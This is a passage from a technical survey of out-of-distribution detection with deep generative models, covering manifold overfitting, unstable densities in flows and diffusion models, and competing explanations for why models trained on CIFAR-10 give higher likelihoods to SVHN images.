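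Aaron and colleagues use the balls to test whether a support has lower dimension than the space around it. On a smooth curve in the plane, every sufficiently small ball has part of its edge not covered by other balls, whereas inside a filled disc, neighbouring balls eventually cover the whole edge of some ball. The test therefore checks whether any ball's edge is fully covered. To recognise a support of full dimension D, however, the test needs balls with a radius of order (log n / n)^(1/D), which hardly shrinks as n grows when D is 3,072.

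### Samples from a reference distribution

Another way to rule out hidden holes is to limit how concentrated Q can be. Fang and colleagues consider pairs whose equal mixture has a density between 1/b and b with respect to a fixed measure μ of finite total size. Q then cannot put all its probability into a tiny hole, because its density there would be too high. If the class has finite VC dimension and contains a perfect rule for every pair, detection is learnable. The measure μ could be area along a manifold, so this result can apply to low-dimensional data. However, P and Q must then lie on the same known manifold and together cover it.

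A newer result uses samples in place of the known measure. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) studies how to learn a yes-or-no rule from examples of "yes" alone. Work since the 1980s had shown that almost no interesting class can be learned this way, not even half-planes. If all the examples lie near one spot, half-planes facing in opposite directions can contain them, so the sample doesn't show where the "no" cases are.

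Lee and colleagues add unlabelled samples from a reference distribution D. In the language of OOD detection, let D* be the mixture of P and Q that the detector will meet. They assume that for known constants σ and q, every set S satisfies

D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q).

Any region that matters in use must therefore also appear in the reference data. For example, if half of the reference data come from D* and the other half from anywhere at all, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. Every class of finite VC dimension then becomes learnable, and the number of samples needed from each source is of the order of

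(VC + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q),

up to logarithmic factors. For a VC dimension of 10, σ = 1/2 and both ε and δ at 0.05, this is about 21,000 samples if q = 1 and about 33 million if q = 2.

Choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the two samples does not work here, because the reference data may also contain draws from P. Lee and colleagues instead solve a sequence of constrained problems. Their theorem does not require a gap, but it assumes that some rule in the class separates P from Q and that the reference data already include the relevant foreign inputs. A large collection of web images might include photographs of house numbers but no output from a faulty sensor.

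A detector that adapts to unlabelled data collected during use still needs assumptions. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers foreign inputs whose scores have exactly the same distribution as the most unusual in-distribution scores. Without labels, an excess of such scores could mean either that foreign inputs have arrived or that ordinary inputs have become more varied. The paper proves that any method without labels needs some assumption to separate the two cases. It adds that the outliers in its benchmarks are far from this worst case.

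## What happens when a density model is fitted to data on a manifold?

A density model has to locate the support of P through the values of p_θ(x), whereas the union-of-balls detector estimates it from distances. Claim (d) in the chain of assumptions is that the density model succeeds. If the data lie on a manifold, the true distribution gives zero probability to everything off the manifold, but flows, VAEs with Gaussian noise and energy-based models (networks that define a density up to an unknown constant) have positive density everywhere.

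This mismatch removes the usual justification for maximum likelihood. When P has an ordinary density p, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and the model is the average of log p(x) minus the average of log p_θ(x). The first average doesn't depend on θ, so raising the likelihood brings the model closer to P. When P lies on a manifold, it has no such density, and the divergence is infinite for all these models. Training can still raise the average log-likelihood, but doing so may not bring the model closer to P.

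### Two points with the wrong weights

Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, illustrate the problem with data that take only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. These two points form a manifold of dimension 0 on a line. The model puts a Gaussian of standard deviation σ on each point, with weight λ on the left one and 1 − λ on the right one. When σ is small, the average log-likelihood is about

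0.3 log λ + 0.7 log(1 − λ) − log σ − ½ log(2π).

| σ | Correct weights (0.3 and 0.7) | Wrong weights (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 3.08 | 2.49 |
| 0.001 | 5.38 | 4.80 |

The wrong weights lower the average log-likelihood by 0.58 nats at every width, and making the Gaussians 1.8 times narrower offsets this. Because the likelihood grows without limit as the Gaussians narrow, a model with the wrong weights can reach any value. A high likelihood therefore shows that the model concentrates its density at the two points, but not that it assigns them the right probabilities.

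At any fixed width, however, the correct weights give the highest likelihood, so an optimiser that kept λ at its best value would find them. The example shows only that maximum likelihood can fail. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also trained a VAE on these data. After they rounded its outputs to the nearer point, it gave the value 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7.

### The manifold overfitting theorem

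Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen on any manifold M of dimension d < D. Choose any distribution P† that has a continuous, positive density along M. Then there is a sequence of models with ordinary densities p₁, p₂, … such that:

- the models' distributions approach P†;
- p_t(x) goes to infinity at every point x of M;
- p_t(x) goes to zero at every point outside M and its boundary.

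The proof blurs P† with Gaussian noise and lets the noise shrink. P† must lie on M, as the true distribution P does, but need not otherwise resemble P. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this outcome manifold overfitting, because the model learns the manifold but not the distribution on it. The original proof requires M to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that the result holds for all smooth manifolds. The model may also never converge, since a sequence that alternates between two choices of P† still has a likelihood that grows without limit.

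Narrowing the density around M raises the likelihood more when the ambient dimension D is high. Noise of standard deviation σ gives a density on M proportional to σ^(−(D−d)), so halving σ adds D − d bits to the log-density. For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072 and d is estimated at 26, that is 3,046 bits per picture. A model that gave frogs half their true probability would lose only one bit on each picture of a frog.

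Manifold overfitting is harder to detect than ordinary overfitting, in which the model memorises the training examples and gives test data a low likelihood. Under manifold overfitting, test data also get very high densities, because new draws from P lie on M too. Adding more training data does not fix the problem.

The theorem applies less directly to digital images, whose pixel values are discrete. Models that treat them as discrete, such as PixelCNN, assign probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Uniform dequantization also limits the likelihood, because the average log-density over an image's unit cube cannot exceed zero. Yet PixelCNN also gave images of house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, so unbounded densities cannot fully explain that result.

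### Experiments on manifold overfitting

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues drew data from a known distribution on the unit circle that was densest on the right. An energy-based model fitted to the data concentrated its density around the circle but put the peak at the top. When they trained an autoencoder and then fitted an energy-based model to its codes, the peak was correctly on the right.

For images, they compared ordinary VAEs with models trained in two steps, using codes of 20 numbers. The table gives FID scores, where lower is better.

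| Model | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 197.4 | 311.5 | 270.3 |
| Larger VAE, trained on images with added Gaussian noise | 185.9 | 302.2 | 257.8 |
| VAE and a flow on its codes, trained together by maximum likelihood | 163.2 | 252.6 | 261.8 |
| VAE first, then a flow on its codes | 70.3 | 52.9 | 175.1 |

The last two rows use the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from the training procedure. This is good evidence that training in two steps helps VAEs.

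The results for autoregressive models are less clear. Added noise lowered the FID on MNIST from 98.7 to 34.7, while the two-step version lowered it only to 72.0. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues consider such scores unreliable because the two-step models' images looked better. They may be right, but their case for these models then depends on visual judgement.

### Why correct models have unstable densities

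Manifold overfitting leaves open whether a better training method could learn the right distribution and still give well-behaved densities. In their 2024 survey, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that it could not. Their theorem covers any sequence of models with ordinary densities that approaches a distribution on a set M, provided that M and its boundary have zero volume. M may have corners or crossings, and the training method doesn't matter. As the models improve:

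- within any distance of any point of M, however small, the density exceeds every limit;
- at almost every point outside M and its boundary, the density keeps coming arbitrarily close to zero, and if it converges, it converges to zero.

The density must therefore change extremely fast near M. In the two-point example with σ = 0.001, moving 0.005 away from a data point divides the density by about 270,000. Adding a penalty to the training objective cannot remove this instability, because a model whose densities stay moderate has not learned the distribution.

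### When a flow loses its inverse

A flow's density formula assumes that the network F is invertible. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) shows that a computer's rounding errors can make the inverse useless even when it exists mathematically. If F⁻¹ stretches distances by at most a factor L, a rounding error δ in F(x) can become an error of up to Lδ in the reconstructed input.

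Many flows consist of coupling blocks, which leave some coordinates unchanged and use them to compute how to alter the others. An additive block only shifts the other coordinates, while an affine block also multiplies them by computed factors. If ten affine blocks each multiply a coordinate by 0.1, the inverse multiplies it by 10¹⁰, and a rounding error of 10⁻⁸ grows to 100. Behrmann and colleagues prove that additive blocks have a fixed limit on stretching over the whole space, whereas affine blocks do not.

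They then passed images through a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and back. The table also covers a Residual Flow, whose layers are designed to limit stretching.

| Images | Glow: infinite reconstruction error | Residual Flow: infinite reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 0% | 0% |
| Places | 24.9% | 0% |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0% |
| Random noise (three kinds) | 100% | 0% |

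Behrmann and colleagues conclude that densities computed where the inverse fails are not meaningful, which makes OOD detection with Glow unreliable. But Glow reconstructed house numbers as accurately as CIFAR-10 images, so this failure does not explain why the house numbers got high likelihoods. Training encourages stability only around the training images, and even there the inverse can be unstable. With a flow trained on celebrity faces, Behrmann and colleagues found badly reconstructed inputs inside the unit cube around a training image.

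### Pieces, holes and invertible maps

Besides rounding, the shape of the support is also an obstacle. A flow and its inverse are both continuous, so they preserve the number of separate pieces and holes in a set. The support of Gaussian noise is a single piece without holes, but image data may lie in many pieces.

Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019), in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, work out what this costs. They use the bi-Lipschitz constant of a map f, which is the smallest number B such that

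|z − z′|/B ≤ |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ B|z − z′|

for all z and z′. If no continuous map with a continuous inverse turns the support of the noise into the support of the data, then B must grow without limit as the model's distribution approaches the true one.

Suppose a map turns a standard Gaussian on a line into two equally likely intervals separated by a gap of width 1. To leave only 0.1% of the probability in the gap, the map must stretch a piece of the line about 0.0025 wide across it, so its slope there averages about 400. Reducing the probability in the gap by a factor of ten requires a slope ten times as steep.

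The theorem also covers data on a manifold, since a low-dimensional set cannot match the support of a D-dimensional Gaussian. Cornish and colleagues prove that B must still be large if the data distribution is only close to one whose support has the wrong shape, as when data on a manifold contain a little noise.

Stability therefore conflicts with accuracy. Residual Flows stay invertible because their bi-Lipschitz constant is bounded, but the same bound limits how well they can fit such data. In two-dimensional examples, a Residual Flow with 10 layers visibly spread probability outside the true support, and one with 100 layers did better. This matters for OOD detection because OOD inputs may lie in the regions where the model wrongly places probability.

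Cornish and colleagues propose choosing the invertible map at random from a continuous family each time the model generates an input. Such a model can learn the support exactly without an infinite bi-Lipschitz constant. But its density is then an integral over all the maps, which they can only bound from below.

### Learning from many noise levels

The manifold overfitting theorem no longer applies once the data contain Gaussian noise. But a small fixed amount of noise leaves the density sharply peaked around the manifold M, and a large amount obscures the distribution that the model should learn. Diffusion models avoid having to choose one amount by learning the score, the gradient of the log-density, at many noise levels.

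Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show what a diffusion model has to learn at low noise. If x is close enough to M to have a unique nearest point Π(x), then the log-density of data with noise of standard deviation σ is approximately

log p_σ(x) ≈ −dist(x, M)²/(2σ²) + log p(Π(x)) − ((D − d)/2) log(2πσ²) + H(x).

Here p is the density of the clean data on the manifold, and H(x) depends on the manifold's curvature. As the noise shrinks, the distance term grows like 1/σ², but the term with p stays the same size. Information about where the manifold lies is therefore much stronger than information about how probability is distributed along it.

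*Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar expansion to explain denoising. For small σ, adding σ² times the score to x gives nearly Π(x), the nearest point on the manifold, so an error δ in the score moves the estimate by only σ²δ. With σ = 0.01, an error of 10 moves it by 0.001. The same error could hide the slope of log p along the manifold if that slope is about 1.

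Li and colleagues prove that samples concentrate on the manifold if the score error grows more slowly than 1/σ². Recovering the distribution requires the error to vanish. Between these two limits, the model can generate realistic images with arbitrary relative frequencies, much as in manifold overfitting. Their theorems assume the exact data distribution and a smooth, closed manifold. They describe their experiments with the image generator Stable Diffusion as preliminary. *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) addresses the harder task of learning the distribution, which also requires controlling the smaller terms.

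Huang and colleagues also study how training could find the manifold. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Train a network at very low noise to map noisy inputs to their nearest points on M, then freeze it.
2. Train a second network to estimate the rest of the score from those points. With its features fixed, this is a regression problem with no misleading local optima.

They prove that the first stage converges to the ideal denoiser, and that the number of samples the second stage needs depends on the manifold's dimension rather than on D. The convergence proof assumes an infinitely wide network and unlimited data, so it does not cover ordinary training. A practical version learns a code by low-noise denoising and then fits a diffusion model to the codes. It matched or outperformed comparable VAE-based models on composite images of handwritten digits and on molecules.

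The expansion of log p_σ is encouraging for OOD detection because the exact density falls extremely fast with distance from M. But the expansion holds only near M, and at low noise the network trains only on inputs near M. The network therefore extrapolates when it computes the score of an out-of-distribution photograph much farther away.

### Learning a code and then a density

Two-step models remove the mismatch in dimension. The first step trains an encoder g, which turns an input into a code of d numbers, and a decoder G, which turns codes back into inputs. The second step freezes both and fits a density model p_Z to the codes. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, work this way.

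Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that if G(g(x)) = x with probability one under P, then decoding the true distribution of the codes gives back P. If g, G and the density of P along M are also smooth enough, the codes have an ordinary density, so maximum likelihood is valid again. The density along the manifold is then

p_X(x) = p_Z(g(x)) / √det(J_Gᵀ J_G),

where J_G is the matrix of partial derivatives of G at g(x). For a circle of radius 2 with the angle as its code, G moves two units along the circle for each unit of angle. A uniform p_Z of 1/(2π) therefore becomes 1/(4π) per unit of length.

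Perfect reconstruction is hard to achieve. The angle jumps from 2π to 0 somewhere on the circle, so no continuous encoder can output it as a single number. The dimension d is also unknown in practice. A code with too few dimensions cannot represent the manifold, and one with too many removes only part of the mismatch.

The code density also cannot show on its own whether an input is in the support, because the encoder assigns codes to inputs off the manifold too. On the unit circle, the points (1, 0) and (5, 0) have the same angle and so the same code density, although only the first is on the circle. The reconstruction error distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the first and 4 for the second. A low reconstruction error does not prove that an input is in the support either, because the decoder may produce points that P never does. In Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' tests of CIFAR-10 against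 SVHN, a flow on the codes of a Wasserstein autoencoder classified 46% of images correctly from code density alone, compared with 19% for an ordinary flow and 50% for guessing.

| Model | Can it give the region off the manifold probability zero? | Value at an input off the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, Gaussian VAE or energy-based model | no, it can only come close | a positive density |
| The same model trained with fixed noise | no | a positive density for the noisy data |
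| Diffusion model | yes, if generation runs to zero noise with an accurate enough score | a positive density at any noise level above zero |
| Two-step model | yes, with perfect reconstruction and the correct code distribution | the density of its code, which may be high |

Diffusion models can therefore learn the manifold without providing a reliable density. The score grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, so in practice generation stops just before that point. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note in their survey that, because of this growth, the deterministic path used to compute the density may not be unique.

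### Density values and membership of the support

A model with an ordinary density assigns positive density to an input whether or not it belongs to the support, so a positive density doesn't establish membership. Even a nearly perfect model need not assign low density to out-of-distribution data. Under the instability theorem, the density tends to zero at *almost* every point off M, which allows exceptions on any set of zero volume. If the out-of-distribution data lie on their own manifold, that manifold has zero volume, so the density could be high on all of it without contradicting the theorem.

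The two-point example shows how little this lowers the likelihood of the data. With the correct weights and σ = 0.001, the density is about 120 at −1 and 279 at 1. Moving one millionth of the probability to a Gaussian at 5 with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁰ makes the density at 5 about 4,000, which is higher than at either data point. Yet the model generates a point near 5 only about once in a million draws, and the average log-likelihood of the data falls by about one millionth of a nat.

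Maximum likelihood does not reward such a spike, but it barely penalizes one. The likelihood can also grow without limit when the density diverges on a larger manifold that contains M. If that larger manifold contained all photographs, a model trained on animals and vehicles could also assign extremely high densities to photographs of house numbers.

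## Why do models give higher likelihood to images from another dataset?

Maximum likelihood barely penalises a model for giving high density to a thin region of foreign images. That does not imply that real foreign images lie in such a region, but in 2018 two groups independently found that they often do. Nalisnick and colleagues, and Choi, Jang and Alemi in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), trained Glow models on CIFAR-10 and found that the models gave pictures of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own pictures. Models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, also gave higher likelihoods to MNIST images than to FashionMNIST's own. Nalisnick and colleagues report these averages in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood.

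| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

The gap for CIFAR-10 adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so the density at a typical image of a house number is about 10^994 times the density at a typical CIFAR-10 image. The likelihood paradox is that the model generates animals and vehicles, never house numbers, even though it gives house numbers the higher density.

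Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The likelihood gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left it nearly unchanged. The effect occurred in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension under the model trained on CIFAR-10.

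Kamkari and colleagues used a flow and a diffusion model to measure how well likelihood alone detects images from another dataset. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) gives scores for many of the same dataset pairs with a Residual Flow. All values in the table are AUROCs.

| In-distribution | Foreign | Flow | Diffusion model | Residual Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
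| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.026 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 | 0.635 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.880 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.085 | 0.952 | – |

All three models fail to detect house numbers when trained on CIFAR-10, but succeed when the two datasets are swapped. The results for FashionMNIST depend much more on the model. The flow and the diffusion model give opposite results on Omniglot, and the Residual Flow detects most MNIST digits. Kim and Yoon enlarged these pictures and copied their grey values into three colour channels, which may have contributed to the difference. The paradox therefore depends on the contents of the two datasets and also on the model or the format of the data.

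The proposed explanations rest on different assumptions about the supports of P and Q, so they differ on whether a perfect model of P would also show the paradox.

| Explanation | Assumption about supports | Could a perfect model show the paradox? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | disjoint | no |
| Low-dimensional foreign data | disjoint manifolds | no |
| Entropy | the same support | yes |
| Typical set | Q lies within the support of P | yes |
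| Network architecture | none | no |

### Misplacing one per cent of the probability

Zhang and colleagues, who blame estimation error, use a counting example to show how small that error can be:

1. P is uniform over a million images, so each has probability 10⁻⁶.
2. Q is uniform over 10,000 other images.
3. The model moves 1% of the probability from the million images to the 10,000 and spreads it evenly.

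Each true image now has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, and each foreign image has probability 10⁻⁶. Every foreign image therefore ranks above every true one, and the AUROC is 0. But the average log-likelihood of true images has fallen by only 0.01, from −13.8155 to −13.8255, and 99% of the images the model generates are still true ones. If there are only 100 foreign images, giving them 0.01% of the probability produces the same ranking and lowers the average log-likelihood of true images by only 0.0001.

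The example requires the foreign set to be much smaller than the true one. Zhang and colleagues find this plausible for the problematic pairs of datasets, because there are far more ways to fill a picture with texture than to make it smooth. A single-colour picture is the extreme case of smoothness, since its first pixel determines all the others. With 256 levels per channel, there are about 17 million such pictures, compared with 10^7,398 possible pictures of CIFAR-10's size.

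The example shows that a model can generate images well and still be terrible at detecting out-of-distribution ones, but not why the misplaced probability goes to images of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues suspect a combination of network architecture and maximum-likelihood training.

### High density in a thin region

Kamkari and colleagues add a geometric reason why the foreign set can be small: its manifold may have a lower dimension. They illustrate this with a model in three-dimensional space that mixes two Gaussians whose centres are far apart. The in-distribution component is a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and ε in the third. The foreign component is a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. If the model gives the needle a share δ of the probability, the ratio of the density at the needle's centre to the density at the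 sheet's centre is

[δ/(1 − δ)] · (σ/ε).

With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the ratio is 10. The table gives the volumes as products of the three standard deviations, leaving out a constant shared by both components.

| | Sheet (in-distribution) | Needle (foreign) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Volume | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Density = probability / volume | about 10,000 | 100,000 |

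The model generates a foreign point only once in a thousand draws, although the foreign points have the highest density.

The example also explains why models trained on complex data give higher likelihood to simple data, but not the reverse. If the needle is the in-distribution component and the sheet is foreign, the factor σ/ε becomes ε/σ. The foreign density is then higher only if δ, the foreign share of what the model generates, is above 0.9999. This cannot happen in a model that generates mostly in-distribution data.

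The size of the measured gap is harder to explain this way. If the two manifolds differ by k dimensions, the density ratio contains the factor (σ/ε)^k. The nearest-neighbour estimates for CIFAR-10 and SVHN were 26 and 19, which gives k = 7. A ratio of 10^994 would then require σ to be at least 10^142 times ε, which is far too large for pixels with 256 levels. The true difference might be hundreds of dimensions, which those estimates would miss. But a foreign component about 2.1 times narrower in each of the 3,072 directions would produce the same ratio with no difference in dimension. The likelihood gap alone is therefore weak evidence for the geometric explanation. The dual-threshold detector that Kamkari and colleagues propose tests it more directly, by estimating the local intrinsic dimension at each input.

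### Entropy and the likelihood of simple data

A different explanation does not require any error in the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity for the average log-likelihood of foreign data:

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is the entropy, which is higher for more varied data. The same identity holds for P, so foreign data score higher on average when

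H(Q) + KL(Q‖P_θ) < H(P) + KL(P‖P_θ).

Even a perfect model, for which KL(P‖P_θ) is zero, meets this condition if the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by more than KL(Q‖P). In the earlier example of Gaussian noise with 10% less contrast, Q has 324 nats less entropy than P in 3,072 dimensions, while KL(Q‖P) is only 32 nats. The lower-contrast noise therefore has a log-likelihood 292 nats higher on average than noise from P under the true density.

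An average gap does not guarantee that most pairs of inputs are in the wrong order. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the share of pairs in the wrong order is at least 1 − s²/m², where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the gap. For the Gaussian noise, this share is at least 97%.

The identity also helps explain why the CIFAR-10 model never generates house numbers. A Glow model trained on SVHN by Nalisnick and colleagues averaged 2.06 bits per dimension on new house numbers, so the entropy of house numbers is at most about 2.06. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.39 on house numbers. Its divergence from the house-number distribution is therefore at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. On average, the density it gives a house number is at least 10^307 times lower than the true house-number density, even though it is higher than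 the density it gives a CIFAR-10 picture.

Because the divergence cannot be negative, no model can give a dataset an average log-likelihood above −H(Q). This is another possible explanation for the direction of the paradox. If the entropy of CIFAR-10 is above 2.06 bits per dimension, as seems likely, its images must have a lower average log-likelihood than SVHN images under the SVHN model. But low entropy only permits a high likelihood, and the model could still give simple images a very low one.

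Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed a related explanation based on variance. The average images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are similar, but the pixels of SVHN vary less in all three colour channels, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They approximated the gap with a second-order expansion around the average image x₀:

E_Q[log p_θ] − E_P[log p_θ] ≈ ½ Tr[ ∇² log p_θ(x₀) (Σ_Q − Σ_P) ],

where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. If the log-density curves downwards at x₀ and Q has the smaller variance, the gap is positive. For a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, they show that the expression favours SVHN whatever the network's weights are. Making pictures greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts. But the expansion is accurate only near the average image, and real pictures lie far from it. Nalisnick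 and colleagues themselves call it crude.

The entropy explanation assumes that Q has the same support as P. If the supports are disjoint and the model is perfect, KL(Q‖P_θ) is infinite and the average log-likelihood of data from Q is minus infinity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that real models give finite values, which suggests that poor fit is part of the problem. We cannot tell how large a part from measured likelihoods, because the 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 is the sum of H(P) and KL(P‖P_θ), and nobody knows either term separately.

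The identity also requires P, Q and the model to have densities with respect to a common measure. Distributions over discrete pixel values meet this requirement, but distributions on different manifolds generally do not. If P lies on a surface and Q on a curve, P's entropy is defined relative to area and Q's relative to length. Measuring in millimetres instead of centimetres would raise P's entropy by 6.6 bits and Q's by 3.3, so the difference between them depends on the unit. The decomposition therefore does not carry over unchanged to models whose own support is a manifold. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conjecture that differences in entropy affect such models less. They cite flows of this kind that were trained on FashionMNIST and correctly gave MNIST lower likelihoods.

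We can partly test the entropy explanation with ratio scores, which divide p_θ by the density r of a second distribution R. The average log-ratio under Q is KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P_θ), so H(Q) cancels. If entropy were the only problem, this correction should help on the difficult pairs of datasets without hurting on the easy ones. Kamkari and colleagues found that correcting a flow's likelihood with an image compressor raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.063 to 0.835, but lowered it for the reverse pair from 0.987 to 0.771. The drop could come from the choice of compressor, since KL(Q‖R) also differs between datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Resultant* that many other corrections also do worse than plain likelihood on the easy pairs, and they describe the cause of the paradox as unresolved.

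### What convolutional networks learn about pixels

None of these accounts explains why a model's errors would raise the likelihood of familiar kinds of photographs. Kamkari and colleagues point to two 2020 papers, by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues, which trace the problem to the networks inside flows. According to these papers, the convolutional networks in image flows mainly capture fine local detail and correlations between nearby pixels. Images of house numbers contain these correlations too, so they also get high likelihoods.

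Suppose that a network predicts each pixel value from its neighbours and models its errors as Gaussian with a standard deviation of ten grey levels, which is correct for its training pictures. If its errors on smoother pictures from another dataset have a standard deviation of only four levels, those pictures receive a log-likelihood 0.61 bits per dimension higher than the training pictures, or about 1,860 bits per picture. If the network is instead trained on the smoother pictures and tested on the rougher ones, the modelled standard deviation is four levels and the actual one is ten, so the rougher pictures score 3.8 bits per dimension lower. In this simplified model, the paradox therefore occurs when a network trained on complex data is tested on simple data, but not the reverse, and it requires no assumption about supports.

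Schirrmeister and colleagues, as Kamkari and colleagues summarise them, attribute the higher likelihoods to some of the codes that a flow computes from an image. Many image flows set aside some codes after the first few layers. For natural photographs, these early codes cluster tightly around zero, where the Gaussian density is highest, whether or not the photographs resemble the training data. Each code that is practically zero adds 0.72 bits more to the log-likelihood than an average draw from the Gaussian would. If half of an image's 3,072 codes were this close to zero, its log-likelihood would be about 1,100 bits higher.

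Choi and colleagues found related evidence that flow models fit the data imperfectly. A perfect flow would place the codes of CIFAR-10 images about 55.4 from the origin. In their Glow models, the average distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54, so even the in-distribution codes were too close to the origin.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones, which are not designed to treat nearby pixels differently from distant ones. Detection improved on the problematic pairs, although the models' likelihoods got worse. This is good evidence that architecture contributes to the paradox in flows, but the evidence for diffusion models is weaker. Goodier and Campbell suggested in 2023 that diffusion networks also prioritize fine detail at low noise levels, but Kamkari and colleagues do not think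 this explains all of the models' odd likelihoods.

The architectural and geometric explanations are compatible. The geometric one explains how a region can have high density but almost no probability, and the architectural one explains why images of house numbers might lie in such a region.

### Does the likelihood of generated images rule out poor fit?

Kamkari and colleagues reject Zhang and colleagues' claim that poor fit causes this. They point out that likelihood also fails to separate a model's own generated images from images from another dataset. Generated images come from the model's distribution by definition, so the model's density is exactly right for them. If images from another dataset still get higher likelihood, poor fit to the in-distribution data cannot be the whole explanation.

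But the counting example predicts the same result. In it, 99% of generated images are true images, each with probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, and every foreign image has a higher probability. The poor fit that Zhang and colleagues describe is probability that the model places outside the support of P, and comparing foreign images with generated ones does not remove it.

Kamkari and colleagues also found positive evidence of poor fit. Generated images almost always had lower likelihoods than real images from the same dataset as the training data. If a model fitted P perfectly, generated and real images would have the same distribution, and so the same distribution of likelihoods. The gap appeared even in models trained on MNIST, which had seemed free of the paradox. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that the gap in flows may arise for a reason given by Schirrmeister and colleagues. Generated images start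 from codes with a standard deviation of 1, while the early codes of real photographs lie much closer to zero.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a good fit. Kamkari and colleagues describe a model that may be accurate except on a set of tiny volume. Zhang and colleagues call the same situation estimation error. If the supports are disjoint, both explanations require the model's density to be wrong at images from the other dataset.

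But likelihood sometimes does separate a model's generated images from those of another dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment, Glow's density separated its own generated images from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.96. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 failed to separate its generated images from faces, but they used a different flow and a cropped version of CelebA, and either could have changed the outcome.

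A more decisive test is to train a model to give foreign images low density and see whether it gets worse at describing P. Zhang and colleagues report that Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a flow by minimising the density of foreign images during training. Zhang and colleagues then did the same with a version of PixelCNN and found that the likelihood of in-distribution images could stay high. The model class therefore contains good models of P that don't show the paradox, at least for the foreign images used in training. This counts against the claim that differences in entropy make the paradox unavoidable. It also shows that ordinary training does not find these models.

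Ensembles provide further evidence of estimation error. Choi and colleagues trained five models on the same data and scored each input by its average log-likelihood minus the variance across the models. This score detected images of house numbers (SVHN), although they had expected it to fail because it does not measure typicality. In their Glow models, the distances of the latent codes from the origin varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. If all five models had learned the true density, they would have assigned the same likelihoods. Averaging their likelihoods does not remove the paradox, which suggests that the models also share a bias.

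### Noise, blur and cartoons

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to images of house numbers while leaving the in-distribution images clean. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or celebrity faces, the AUROC rose from a very low value to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 2.6 grey levels.

The limit on average log-likelihood predicts a threshold close to this. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.67 grey levels has an entropy of 3.46 bits per dimension, which is what Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow needed for CIFAR-10 pictures. With any more noise, no model could give the noisy house numbers a higher average likelihood than Glow gave CIFAR-10. We cannot use the experiment to decide between the explanations, because enough noise lowers the likelihood of house numbers under every model, whatever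 made it high to begin with.

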